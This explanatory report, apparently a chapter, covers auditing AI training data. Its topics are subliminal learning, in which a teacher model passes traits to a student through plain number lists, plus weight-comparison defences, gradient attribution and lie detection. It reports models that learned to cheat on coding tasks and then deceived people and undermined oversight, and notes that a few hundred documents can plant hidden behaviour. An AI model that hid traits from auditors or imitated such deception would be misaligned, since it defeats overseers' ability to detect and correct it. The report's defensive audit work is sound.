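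1. Researchers tell a model, in standing instructions called a system prompt, that it loves a certain animal. This model is the "teacher".
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train an unaltered copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

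Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 lists and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing identified it as ChatGPT. The teacher's traits can also be harmful.

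An auditor reading this data would see 10,000 rows like "412, 533, 654". Cloud and colleagues had other AI models examine the data, and none could identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the numbers have no meaning by themselves. They propose that accidental connections inside the teacher link "owl" to slightly different numbers, and that the student can decode these because it has the same connections. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one pair and 1.3 in another, which fits this explanation.

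It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they trained the student with the default prompt but tested it without one. They call the effect fragile and could not produce it in Llama 3.1. But Hadley and Gultepe, who used three times as many lists and tuned their training settings, got a version of Llama 3.1 to choose the target animal almost every time. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using a training service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose. A developer shouldn't assume that the effect can't occur in its own models.

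When a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from number sequences, auditors can learn more from records of how the developer made the data than from the numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote each synthetic dataset and whether it shares an ancestor with the audited model. The auditor should also ask for the teacher's system prompt, which in these experiments stated the trait outright but was not in the student's training data.

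Where the developer suspects a teacher but doesn't know what is wrong with it, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose comparing weights. The suspect teacher produces datasets for several different tasks, and the auditor trains a fresh copy of the student on each. Skills such as coding should change the weights by different amounts from one dataset to the next, but a trait of the teacher should change them by about the same amount every time. For any direction v in which the weights can move, the auditor computes

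inconsistency(v) = (variance of the movement along v across datasets) / (average movement along v)².

A trait should have a low value. The auditor then exaggerates the most consistent change and reads the model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects. In tests on animal preferences, the altered model brought up the animal unprompted. The method always finds some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method also requires the student's original weights and enough computing power to train it several times.

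### Tracing an answer back to its sources

An auditor can also work backwards, starting with a troubling answer and looking for the training examples that caused it, which is called training data attribution. An example's influence is how much more or less likely the model is to give that answer than if it had been trained without the example. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every example.

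A cheaper method uses gradients. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how changing each weight would affect the model's prediction of that text. In its simplest form, the score is

influence ≈ gradient(answer) · gradient(example),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the score is high, a training step on the example would also make the answer more likely.

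Computing an example's gradient takes about as much work as training on it once, so scoring an entire pretraining collection would take about as much computation as a full pass of pretraining. The auditor could store compressed gradients for later questions. At 1,000 two-byte numbers per document, 10 billion documents would take up 20 terabytes, but the first pass would still be necessary. Searching for a shortlist of, say, 100,000 documents and scoring only those would take far less computation. However, a text search would never link insecure code to a model's praise for dictators.

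Post-training data is small enough to score in full. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies the method to emergent misalignment, comparing the gradients of the insecure code with those of the harmful answers. For subliminal learning, Hadley and Gultepe biased teacher models by directly altering their internal signals, and found that the average gradient of the teachers' number lists pointed partly towards the bias. They also warn that even a correct trace might not explain much, because it would only link a list of numbers to a fondness for owls.

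Attribution is more useful when a person can recognise the cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that apply a learned habit in the wrong situations. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then gave 13 as the correct sum. The paper introduces one tool to find such failures and another to trace them to patterns in the training data, such as a style of question that usually came with a certain kind of answer. Experiments that changed the data confirmed some of the causes.

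Researchers found failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but traced failures to training data in Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its training data. An auditor in a secure research environment could do the same for a commercial model. Tracing known failures is probably the best current use of data inspection for questions about behaviour, because the auditor already knows what needs explaining.

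### When models learn from rewards or from other models

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each attempt. The model being trained generates most of the text it learns from, and that text doesn't exist until training starts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini this way, with graders that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or car repair. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these tests, although no one had written bad answers for it to copy. An auditor who read the questions would have found ordinary requests, because the cause was in the grader's instructions. In a separate test, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and undermined oversight more often.

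The auditor needs the tasks, every version of the grader, and a sample of the model's attempts with their scores. The developer has to save these attempts during training. A run with 100,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt, would produce 64 billion tokens, which is small compared with a pretraining collection. With such records, outsiders could have checked OpenAI's finding that cheating became more common during a training run before the Hugging Face breach.

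Fixed examples still affect the behaviour of models that later learn from rewards. Murray and colleagues observed odd habits in Tülu 3 after its reinforcement learning had finished, and traced them to the earlier stage when it learned from example answers.

When a model is trained on another model's outputs, the auditor can read those outputs, but much of the explanation for the trained model's behaviour lies in the model that produced them. If that model was a competitor's chatbot, the developer may not know how it was trained. The auditor can then record only which chatbot the developer used, when, and with what prompts.

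### Trading one kind of access for another

Training data can't settle most questions about a model's behaviour, so auditors also have to test the model. Goyal and colleagues, whose experiments with small auditing networks were discussed earlier, use "data" to mean an auditor's questions to the model and its replies, not training data.

They report these figures for the two tasks described earlier and for a third, detecting lies:

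- **Measuring unequal treatment of two groups.** With a reasonably large auditing network, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Detecting swapped responses.** An auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries or however much computing power they had.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** The score is the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. With 3,000 examples but no view inside the model, it was 0.90. With 100 examples and a view of one internal layer, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and that layer it was 0.98.

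The lie detector was much worse at recognising kinds of lies it had not been trained on. Even with the most examples and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden aim would face the same difficulty, so the high scores are weak evidence that such an audit would work.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could add training data as a resource. A study that did this could give some teams the data without the weights and others the weights without the data, which would answer the question that the hidden-objective experiment left open.

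### What data inspection contributes to common claims

| Claim about the model | What inspecting the data contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| It was trained on a given work | Most of the evidence. A match settles the question if the developer trained on those files. Finding no match is weaker, because the developer may have used a summary or imitation | Proof that the files are genuine and complete. Membership inference can suggest where to look |
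| It never saw the test questions | Strong evidence about exact copies, and an estimate for reworded ones | New questions of equal difficulty, to see whether the score drops |
| It is unbiased | A guide to what to test, such as groups that are rarely mentioned or often insulted | Comparisons of how the finished model treats different groups |
| It has no dangerous knowledge | Evidence that particular texts are present or absent. The model may still piece together the same knowledge from ordinary textbooks | Tests by specialists, including attempts to get past the model's refusals |
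| It has no hidden aims | A chance of finding documents or examples that teach one. Finding none proves little, since 250 documents can plant a behaviour and number lists can carry a trait | Long questioning, a view inside the model, and records of its graders and teacher models |
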